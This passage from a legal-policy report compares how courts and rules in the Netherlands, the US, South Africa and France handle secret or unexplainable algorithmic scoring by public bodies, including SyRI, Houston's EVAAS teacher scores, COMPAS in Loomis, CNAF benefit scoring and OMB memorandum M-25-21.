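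The law also had defects that publishing the model would not have fixed. Each participating body decided whether its own data were necessary, and no independent body reviewed the full combination of data in advance. The committee that advised the minister consisted of organisations with an interest in catching fraud. The government had assessed the law's effect on privacy before the GDPR applied, but did not repeat the assessment for each project.

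The court considered these defects together with the secrecy, so the judgment does not establish that secrecy alone would have been enough to stop SyRI. A smaller system might have been upheld, since the court distinguished SyRI from earlier cases in which Dutch judges had accepted risk profiles that used limited data and objective criteria.

### What the court struck down

The court declared that the provisions authorising SyRI (Section 65 of the SUWI Act and Chapter 5a of the accompanying decree) had no binding effect. Formally, this applied only to the four organisations that won and the people whose interests they represent. But one of those organisations represents all Dutch citizens, so the restriction made little practical difference.

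Two individuals had also sued, but the court did not consider their claims because they could not show a concrete connection between their lives and SyRI's data processing. The organisations did not need to show such a connection because they challenged the law itself, which is also why they could obtain a much broader remedy than the Austrian ban on scoring one man.

The court left in place the general provision that lets public bodies share data to fight fraud. It also refused to order the government to disclose the risk models from two projects or to destroy the data it had collected. It pointed to a separate administrative procedure for disclosure. The claimants therefore succeeded in removing SyRI's legal basis but did not get an explanation of how the system worked.

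The claimants also argued that a risk report was an automated decision, which Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits. They said analysts who only removed false hits were not exercising meaningful judgment. The court accepted that a report significantly affected the person concerned, even if no investigation followed. However, it did not decide whether the decision was automated or whether an exception applied, because it could resolve the case under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judgment is therefore not authority on whether an unexplained decision breaches Article 22, but it does show that Article 8 can apply to a system that only suggests whom to investigate.

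The government did not appeal. The Dutch state secretary for social affairs and employment told parliament in a letter of 23 April 2020 (*Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid*) that public bodies could no longer use SyRI in its current form and that the ministry would not consider new requests.

By then no SyRI projects were running, and the ministry had received no new requests for some time. According to Privacy First, one of the organisations that sued, several municipalities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit. The state secretary conceded that SyRI had not proved its worth in fighting fraud, and gave this as one reason for not appealing. Other risk-based checks continued, and the ministry planned to develop a new instrument with sufficient privacy safeguards.

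### A score that teachers could not check

In the 2011–12 school year, the Houston Independent School District began to judge teachers partly by how much their students' test results improved. It bought the scores from the software company SAS, whose system is called EVAAS. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) describes how it worked. In general, the software compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the state average for the same grade or course. This produced a "value-added" score, meant to measure what the teacher had contributed. The software then divided that score by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty:

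Teacher Gain Index = value-added score ÷ standard error

An index of 2 or more put a teacher in the highest of five categories, and an index below −2 put her in the lowest. Suppose two teachers both have a standard error of 2, and their value-added scores are −3.98 and −4.02. Their indexes are then −1.99 and −2.01, so only the second teacher falls into the lowest category, although their students' results are almost the same.

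A teacher could lose her job because of a low score. Student performance made up half of the overall appraisal from 2012 to 2014. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and assessed school principals partly on whether it met this goal. The district fell well short, but between 20% and 25% of these teachers left in each of the three school years from 2011 to 2014.

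SAS treated its algorithms and software as trade secrets and would not disclose them even to the district. The district did not check the scores or hire anyone else to do so. Teachers received a general description of the method, a list of their students, and the percentage of each student's instruction they were responsible for. They could not recalculate their scores from this, and their expert witness could not recalculate them either, despite having far more access to the computer code than any teacher.

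Even a teacher who found a mistake could not expect a prompt correction. The district said it would have to pay for a new analysis of all its teachers, which might change everyone else's scores. The judge saw a deeper problem in that a teacher could not verify her own score without the data behind all the others, because the scores depended on one another.

### The due process argument

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states from depriving people of property without due process of law. Judge Stephen Smith found that most of the teachers had a protected property interest in their jobs, at least until their current contracts ended. The teachers could sue before being dismissed because a realistic threat of dismissal was enough to seek an order against future use of the scores, rather than damages.

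Under earlier case law, a teacher facing dismissal must be told the reason in enough detail to show any error. The judge relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after drug tests showed traces of cocaine. Their urine samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. The appeals court overturned the dismissals, even though the controllers knew how the laboratory generally worked and had been able to question its director. The judge thought the teachers' argument was even stronger in one respect, because drug tests are well established while experts disagree about value-added scores.

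The district's general explanation was not enough, and an individual explanation like the one on a US credit notice might not have been enough either. The judge was concerned with whether the software had used the right data and followed its own rules. A teacher could not check that from a letter saying that weak maths results had lowered her score.

A district could instead use an extremely complex model but give teachers the code and all the data. An expert might then reproduce every score, even if nobody could explain in plain words why a teacher received hers. The judge's reasoning is therefore better suited to stopping a secret system than an incomprehensible one.

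The district objected that the teachers could not force SAS to reveal its trade secrets. The judge agreed, but held that if an agency violates due process by using secret algorithms for such serious decisions, a court should strike down the agency's policy rather than force the company to disclose its secrets. SAS could therefore keep its algorithm secret, but the district risked losing the right to dismiss teachers based on SAS's scores. For credit scores, the CJEU instead requires an authority or court to examine the trade secret, and that body may order disclosure.

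### What the judge decided and what the parties settled

The district had asked for summary judgment, a ruling in its favour without a trial. In an opinion of 4 May 2017, the judge granted it on every claim except one and did not prohibit anything.

| Claim | The teachers' complaint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural due process | They could not verify or effectively contest their scores | Could go to trial |
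| Substantive due process: rationality | The scores were a biased and unstable measure of teaching | Rejected |
| Substantive due process: vagueness | The system did not show them how to get better ratings | Rejected |
| Equal protection | Supervisors had to bring other ratings into line with the scores | Rejected |

The Houston ruling separates opacity from the system's other alleged defects more clearly than the SyRI judgment does. The judge held that the constitution allows governments to use blunt tools, even a measure as poor as the teachers claimed the scores were. Only the teachers' inability to check the scores could still lead to an order against using them.

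The parties settled in October 2017, so there was no trial. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the American Federation of Teachers, the district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss a teacher as long as she cannot independently test or challenge her score. It also agreed to create a panel to advise on teacher appraisals and to pay $237,000 towards the lawsuit's costs.

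Under these terms, the district cannot use a score to dismiss a teacher if there is no way to check it, and no regulator or judge has to intervene first. That is close to a true trigger, although it comes from a contract and binds only one district. As reported, the terms cover only dismissals, so the district could again use the scores for bonuses, as it had before.

The lawsuit did not stop a running system either, because the district had ended its contract with SAS in 2016 and calculated no scores for the 2015–16 school year. The judge let the case continue because the district was still considering value-added models, including SAS's. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reported that the district had not replaced SAS when the parties settled. The president of the local union thought the settlement would in practice end dismissals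 based on such scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the judge's standard.

The Texas Education Agency's *Update on Teacher Evaluations in Texas*, which concerns a separate agreement, confirmed that other Texas districts could keep using value-added scores or choose any other valid measure of student growth.

### Why Wisconsin accepted a secret score

Less than a year before the Houston opinion, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider risk scores calculated by a secret method when sentencing offenders. The defendant in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS, a risk assessment tool made by Northpointe, rated him a high risk on all three of its scales,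 and the judge mentioned this when refusing him probation. Northpointe would not reveal how COMPAS weighed the factors, so Loomis argued that he could not check whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information.

The court rejected this argument without dissent. Loomis had received the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers, many of them about his criminal record. He could correct a wrong answer or argue that other facts made the score misleading. The Houston teachers could do much less, because they lacked most of the data behind their scores. But this doesn't fully answer Loomis's complaint, because if the report had listed 12 arrests instead of 11, he could have pointed out the mistake but not shown how much it had raised his score.

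The weight given to the score explains the different outcomes better. The sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and Loomis's lawyer acknowledged that he would not have challenged a sentence that didn't mention the tool. Houston's school district also argued that its scores were only one factor, but its targets for removing low-scoring teachers made this hard to believe. Loomis's sentence was not an automated decision in the sense used here, because a judge with real discretion chose it and gave other reasons for it.

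This distinction depends heavily on what the sentencing judge said afterwards. At sentencing, however, he had listed the risk assessment among his reasons for refusing probation. A judge who wants his sentence to stand has a motive to say later that the score made no difference. Even if he is sincere, he may not know how much the score affected his view of the rest of the file.

The court also barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and from treating it as the determining factor in whether the person can safely be supervised in the community. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote in a separate opinion that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it, because reliance would violate due process. These limits would still apply if Northpointe published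 its formula, because the court based them mainly on what COMPAS was designed for and on the fact that it predicts the behaviour of groups, not individuals.

Secrecy led only to a requirement that any report containing a COMPAS score include a warning to the judge that the company has kept the weighting secret. The judge then knows to be careful, but still can't tell whether the score is too high or too low.

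Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but considered the court's lack of understanding a significant problem. The judges had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers, yet they had refused to let Northpointe submit a brief. A similar lack of insight counted against the government in The Hague, which had to justify its system. In Wisconsin, the defendant has to prove that a judge relied on an improper factor, so gaps in the court's knowledge are more likely to hurt him. On 26 June 2017, the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

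### A recent ruling on South African grants

A more recent South African case superficially resembles the Dutch and Houston cases. On 23 January 2025, the High Court in Pretoria found several regulations on the Social Relief of Distress grant unconstitutional, according to Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* (2026). The country's social security agency accepted applications only online and vetted them automatically. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) reported that the government had appealed and that the Supreme Court of Appeal had not yet heard the case as of August 2026.

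The main objection to this system seems to be that nobody reviews its mistakes. allAfrica's *Flawed SASSA Grant Algorithms Deepen Inequality and Violate Constitutional Rights* (2026) gives the example of an unemployed person who collects money from friends and relatives for an aunt's funeral. The agency then rejects the person's application, citing their bank account. The applicant needs a human reviewer who will recognise that the money was for a funeral. In September 2026, while the appeal was pending, the automated checks were apparently still excluding people.

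## Rules that forbid use without explanation or safeguards: France and US federal agencies

In The Hague and Houston, people had to sue before anyone restricted the use of a secret system. France and the US federal government have rules that set out in advance when public bodies may not use one. A French authority may not let an algorithm alone make a decision about a person unless it can explain to that person how the algorithm worked in their case. US agencies must stop using high-impact AI that lacks certain safeguards, but the required safeguards don't include an explanation.

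### When a French authority may leave a decision to software

France has required some openness about the algorithms public authorities use since its Digital Republic Act of 2016. According to an official answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, an individual decision based on an algorithm must include an explicit notice that one was used. The person can then ask for the rules behind the algorithm and the main features of how the authority applied it. These duties also apply when software only helps to make the decision.

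In 2018, the French parliament adapted the country's data protection act to the GDPR and allowed authorities to base individual decisions solely on an algorithm. A group of senators challenged the law before the Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel), which reviews legislation against the constitution. Its *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld the provision because of the conditions attached to it, and specified what those conditions prohibit. Most of the conditions are now in Article 47 of the data protection act.

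| Condition | If the authority doesn't meet it |
|---|---|
| The decision states that it is based on an algorithm | The decision is void |
| The person can obtain the algorithm's main features on request | If official secrecy prevents this, the algorithm may not be the sole basis |
| An administrative appeal is available, and software alone does not decide it | The algorithm may not be the sole basis |
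| The algorithm uses no sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin | The algorithm may not be the sole basis |
| The authority controls the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain its use in detail | The algorithm may not be the sole basis |

Under the second condition, a French authority may not automate a decision if it cannot reveal how its algorithm works without harming, say, national defence or the detection of offences. By contrast, the CJEU's 2025 ruling lets a credit agency keep scoring people while an authority or court weighs its claim to a trade secret. The Council was referring to the state's secrets and did not discuss software vendors that withhold their formulas, but an authority that doesn't know the formula would probably fail the last condition anyway.

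The wording of that condition comes from Paula Forteza, who steered the bill through the lower house. The draft already required authorities to keep control of their algorithms. *Amendement n° CL237* (Forteza, 2018) added that they must do so in order to be able to explain to the person concerned, "en détails et sous une forme intelligible" (in detail and in an intelligible form), how they applied the processing to that person.

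The Council also concluded that an algorithm cannot be the sole basis of an individual decision if it can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

This still allows some machine learning. A model that an authority trains once and then leaves unchanged does not revise its own rules, and monthly retraining seems permissible if staff check and approve each version before using it. A complex model is more likely to fail the legal test because nobody can explain it in detail than because it revises its own rules. On request, a French authority must disclose the data it used, the parameters and their weighting as applied to the person's situation, and the operations the software carried out. An authority using a simple points formula could put all this on one page, but one using a model whose factors interact may have no fixed weights to disclose.

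### A missing notice and a missing explanation

Article 47 requires the notice "à peine de nullité", meaning that a decision without it is void. This sanction has applied since July 2020 and covers only the notice, and only for decisions that software makes alone. Nothing in the article makes a decision void because an official failed to answer a later request for an explanation.

Suppose a town uses a points formula to allocate nursery places and refuses 300 families, but someone has accidentally deleted the notice from the letter template. All 300 refusals are defective, but each stands until the town withdraws it or an administrative court annuls it. Families normally have two months to sue. If ten sue in time, the court can annul those ten refusals. The town then has to repair the template, but it can keep the formula and refuse the same families again in letters that contain the notice.

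Suppose the letters are in order, but the town has replaced the formula with a model that no employee can explain. The families have no complaint under the notice rule. However, the town may no longer let the software decide alone, even about families who never ask for reasons. It has to go back to the formula or have employees make the decisions, without waiting for a regulator or court. Of the rules discussed so far, this one comes closest to making a missing explanation a true trigger. It also avoids the timing problem under the GDPR, because the test is whether the authority is *able* to explain, which it can check before it refuses anyone.

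The town could also keep the model and have employees use it to help them make decisions. It would still have to give families the notice and, on request, the information about the algorithm, but the prohibition and the express sanction of nullity would no longer apply. If the employees approve every output without reading it, however, a family could argue that they exercise no real judgment and the software still decides alone, as Uber's drivers successfully argued in Amsterdam.

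The French rule is also harder to avoid because "algorithm" is defined broadly. *Contrôle des algorithmes et droit du contentieux administratif français* (Guglielmi, 2023) starts from an official 1989 definition, under which any defined sequence of elementary operations that leads to a solution can qualify, including a points formula as well as a neural network.

Enforcement is weak because the authority itself judges whether it can explain its algorithm, and nobody has to approve that judgment in advance. A court can demand the algorithm's characteristics in a lawsuit, but if a person's letter lacks the notice that an algorithm was used, she may never find out that she has grounds to sue. It is unclear whether any French court has annulled a decision because the notice was missing.

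Article 47 also covers private firms. When a firm relies on the GDPR's exceptions for contracts or consent, the article allows the automated decision only if the firm discloses the rules and main features of the processing to anyone who asks. Someone refused a loan in France can therefore argue that the decision is lawful only with this disclosure, a point the GDPR leaves unclear. The firm may withhold secrets protected by law, but after the CJEU's 2025 ruling it could hardly use that exception to withhold all explanation.

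### The exception for university admissions

French universities receive applications through a national platform, Parcoursup, and some use algorithms to help sort the candidates. A law of March 2018 treats these universities as having met the notice and publication duties if they tell candidates they can ask for the criteria and the educational reasons for the decision. The purpose is to keep the selection committees' deliberations secret.

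The national students' union, UNEF, challenged this exception, but the Conseil constitutionnel upheld it, partly because the committees must assess the candidates themselves and may not leave the decision to an algorithm (*Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020*, 2020). The Conseil also required each institution to publish its criteria after the admissions round and to state how far it had used an algorithm.

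A rejected candidate can therefore learn the reasons for her own result and, later, the general role of the software, but she may not learn how many points each school grade was worth. The exception reduces what an institution has to reveal when it combines software with human judgment, but it doesn't permit unexplained automation.

### The lawsuit over benefit scores

The largest French dispute concerns the family benefits agency, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), which scores recipients to decide whom to check for errors and overpayments. The agency produces about 13 million scores a month, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) by La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group that leads a coalition against the scoring.

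The coalition, then 15 organisations, sued in October 2024 before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. It asked the court to annul the agency director's implicit refusal of 16 September 2024 to end the scoring. In French law, an authority's silence can count as a refusal. Ten more organisations joined the case in January 2026.

The grounds in La Quadrature du Net's *Application instituting proceedings* (2024) include Article 22 of the GDPR and discrimination claims, one of which is that targeting single-parent families is sex discrimination. If the coalition wins only on discrimination, the case will provide little guidance on explanations.

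The argument under Article 22 depends on whether a score is itself a decision. Cnaf (2026) describes the software as a statistical aid for targeting checks. On this view, employees look at the file and then make any decision that affects a family's benefits. The coalition can answer with the CJEU's SCHUFA ruling, which treats a score as a decision if someone draws strongly on it. That ruling concerned the refusal of a contract, so the coalition has to show that being selected for a check is similarly serious. For this, it can cite the SyRI case, in which the judges accepted that a risk report by itself significantly affected a person.

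If the Conseil d'État treated the score as an individual decision made by software alone, the French conditions would also apply, and the agency would have to tell people that an algorithm had selected them. The agency had also refused to disclose the source code of the version in use. If its only reason was that disclosure would hamper fraud detection, the Council's rule on secrecy would have forbidden it to rely on the algorithm alone.

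The agency has since become more open. It introduced a new model in January 2026 and released the source code on 15 January. Cnaf (2026) also reports that it has adopted a charter on algorithms and AI and set up an ethics committee whose members include associations of benefit recipients. These steps may help the public discuss the model, but publishing source code does not give individuals an explanation. To understand why the agency is checking her, a mother needs to know which of her circumstances raised her score.

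The agency also did not release the model it was using when the lawsuit began. La Quadrature du Net (2026) says it requested that version on 28 January 2026 and had received no answer by its next submission. It also relies on an internal agency study of both models, which the group says acknowledged discriminatory effects. This could matter if the agency argues that the new model has made the case pointless.

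In January, the coalition expected a public hearing in the spring (La Quadrature du Net, 2026). No ruling appears to have become public by early December. The coalition also wants the judges to refer the case to the CJEU. A referral could settle the question for the whole EU but would probably add more than a year. The lawsuit has not halted the scoring, and the agency replaced one model with another while the case was pending.

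### What US agencies must do about high-impact AI

The US rule for federal agencies is memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). Vought issued it on 3 April 2025 as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies operate. The memorandum is mainly meant to speed up the use of AI, but it sets minimum practices for "high-impact" uses.

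A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact, including decisions on federal benefits and loans, immigration risk assessments and parole. Human oversight doesn't change whether a use is high-impact. If an employee signs every refusal of a benefit, the French prohibition may therefore not apply, but the American rule still does.

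If a high-impact use does not comply with the seven minimum practices, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had implemented the practices. Losing the ability to explain individual results would rarely breach any of them.

| Minimum practice | Would a loss of explanations breach it? |
|---|---|
| Test the AI before deployment | No |
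| Assess its impact, with review by someone who did not develop it | Not by itself |
| Monitor it for poor performance and adverse effects | Only if the agency can no longer detect them |
| Train and assess the people who operate it | Possibly, if they can no longer interpret the output |
| Ensure suitable human oversight and accountability | Possibly, if staff cannot oversee a result without reasons |
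| Offer timely human review and appeals, when appropriate | Not if the reviewer can decide the case afresh |
| Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate | No |

The testing rules even allow for systems that the agency cannot inspect. An agency without access to the code, model or data can query the system and observe the outputs, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results. These tests may show how often a model makes mistakes, but not why it refused a particular person.

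Under another part of the memorandum, agencies' internal policies should aim to promote models that are "inherently more explainable, where possible". This aim carries no duty to discontinue models that are less explainable.

Suppose an agency uses a model to assess disability claims, and an update breaks the tool that lists the model's reasons. The agency can probably keep using the model under M-25-21 if it has tested the model, its operators know what the scores mean, and reviewers reconsider each contested refusal from the medical file. If it then closes its review office, it may have to stop using the model, even though the model is no harder to explain than before.

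The agency could still be breaking other laws, which M-25-21 leaves in place. Federal administrative law generally requires an agency to briefly state its grounds when it denies a written application, and the constitutional right to due process that helped the Houston teachers also binds the federal government.

The US duty to discontinue is stricter in one respect than the duty to suspend under the EU AI Act. A US agency that skipped the impact assessment must stop using its model even if the model has harmed nobody, whereas an EU deployer must suspend use only if it has reason to think the system may present a risk. The US test also leaves less room for dispute, because it is easy to check whether an assessment exists.

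But the memorandum covers fewer kinds of software than the French rule. Its definition of AI excludes systems whose behaviour follows only from rules that people wrote. If SyRI was the simple decision tree that the Dutch government described, a US agency could run something similar without adopting any of the seven practices. The memorandum also doesn't cover AI in national security systems, and its minimum practices don't apply to the intelligence agencies.

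### Waivers, pilots and who checks

An agency can keep a non-compliant system running if its chief AI officer waives one or more of the practices for that particular use. The officer must find in writing that complying would, on balance, leave people less safe or their rights less secure, or that it would seriously obstruct the agency's essential work, and must recertify the waiver every year. The second ground might well apply to a benefits agency with 50,000 claims waiting and no staff to replace its model, and such an agency would also have the most to lose from a halt.

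Pilot programmes are exempt too. The chief AI officer must certify them, they must be limited in scale and duration, and people should be able to opt out when possible. The memorandum sets no maximum number of people or months. An official can also determine that a use in one of the 15 categories isn't high-impact, for example because employees give the output little weight.

An agency's chief AI officer is responsible for both promoting AI and overseeing compliance, and so has a reason to be lenient. The agency must report a waiver to OMB within 30 days, but neither OMB nor any other outside body has to approve it. The main check is that agencies must publish a summary of each waiver and its justification, to the extent the law allows.

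The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a person who is denied a benefit cannot enforce the agency's duty to discontinue use. They can use whatever appeal the agency offers or sue under another law. In France, by contrast, a person can ask a court to annul the decision on the ground that the authority broke the rule on algorithms.

### What changed from the 2024 memorandum

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, the Office of Management and Budget's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which the Biden administration issued in March 2024. M-24-10 also required agencies to stop using non-compliant AI after 1 December 2024. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, M-25-21 merged two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, and kept the waivers, testing, impact assessments, monitoring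 and human intervention.

The differences are larger for people affected by a decision. Under the 2024 memorandum, agencies had to notify individuals when AI led to an adverse decision about them and tell them about any right to appeal. Agencies also had to let people opt out of AI in favour of a human where practicable. The seven practices of 2025 include none of these duties. The Federation of American Scientists says recourse processes help build trust in government AI, but an appeal is less useful to someone who doesn't know that AI was involved.

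However, the 2024 memorandum did not make an explanation a general condition of use either. Agencies only had to follow any existing duties to explain their decisions, so an agency with no such duty could send a notice without reasons and still comply.

The earlier memorandum let agencies ask OMB for an extension of up to a year for a particular use. M-25-21 has no extension clause, so an agency that missed the April 2026 deadline had to stop the use unless it had a waiver or qualified for another exemption.

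It is unclear how many uses agencies have waived or discontinued since then. Waivers should be easier to trace than discontinued uses, because agencies have to publish them. The memorandum does not require an agency to announce that it has stopped using a system or explain why. The public might notice only that a use has disappeared from the agency's annual inventory, which could equally mean that the contract expired or that the agency bought a newer system.
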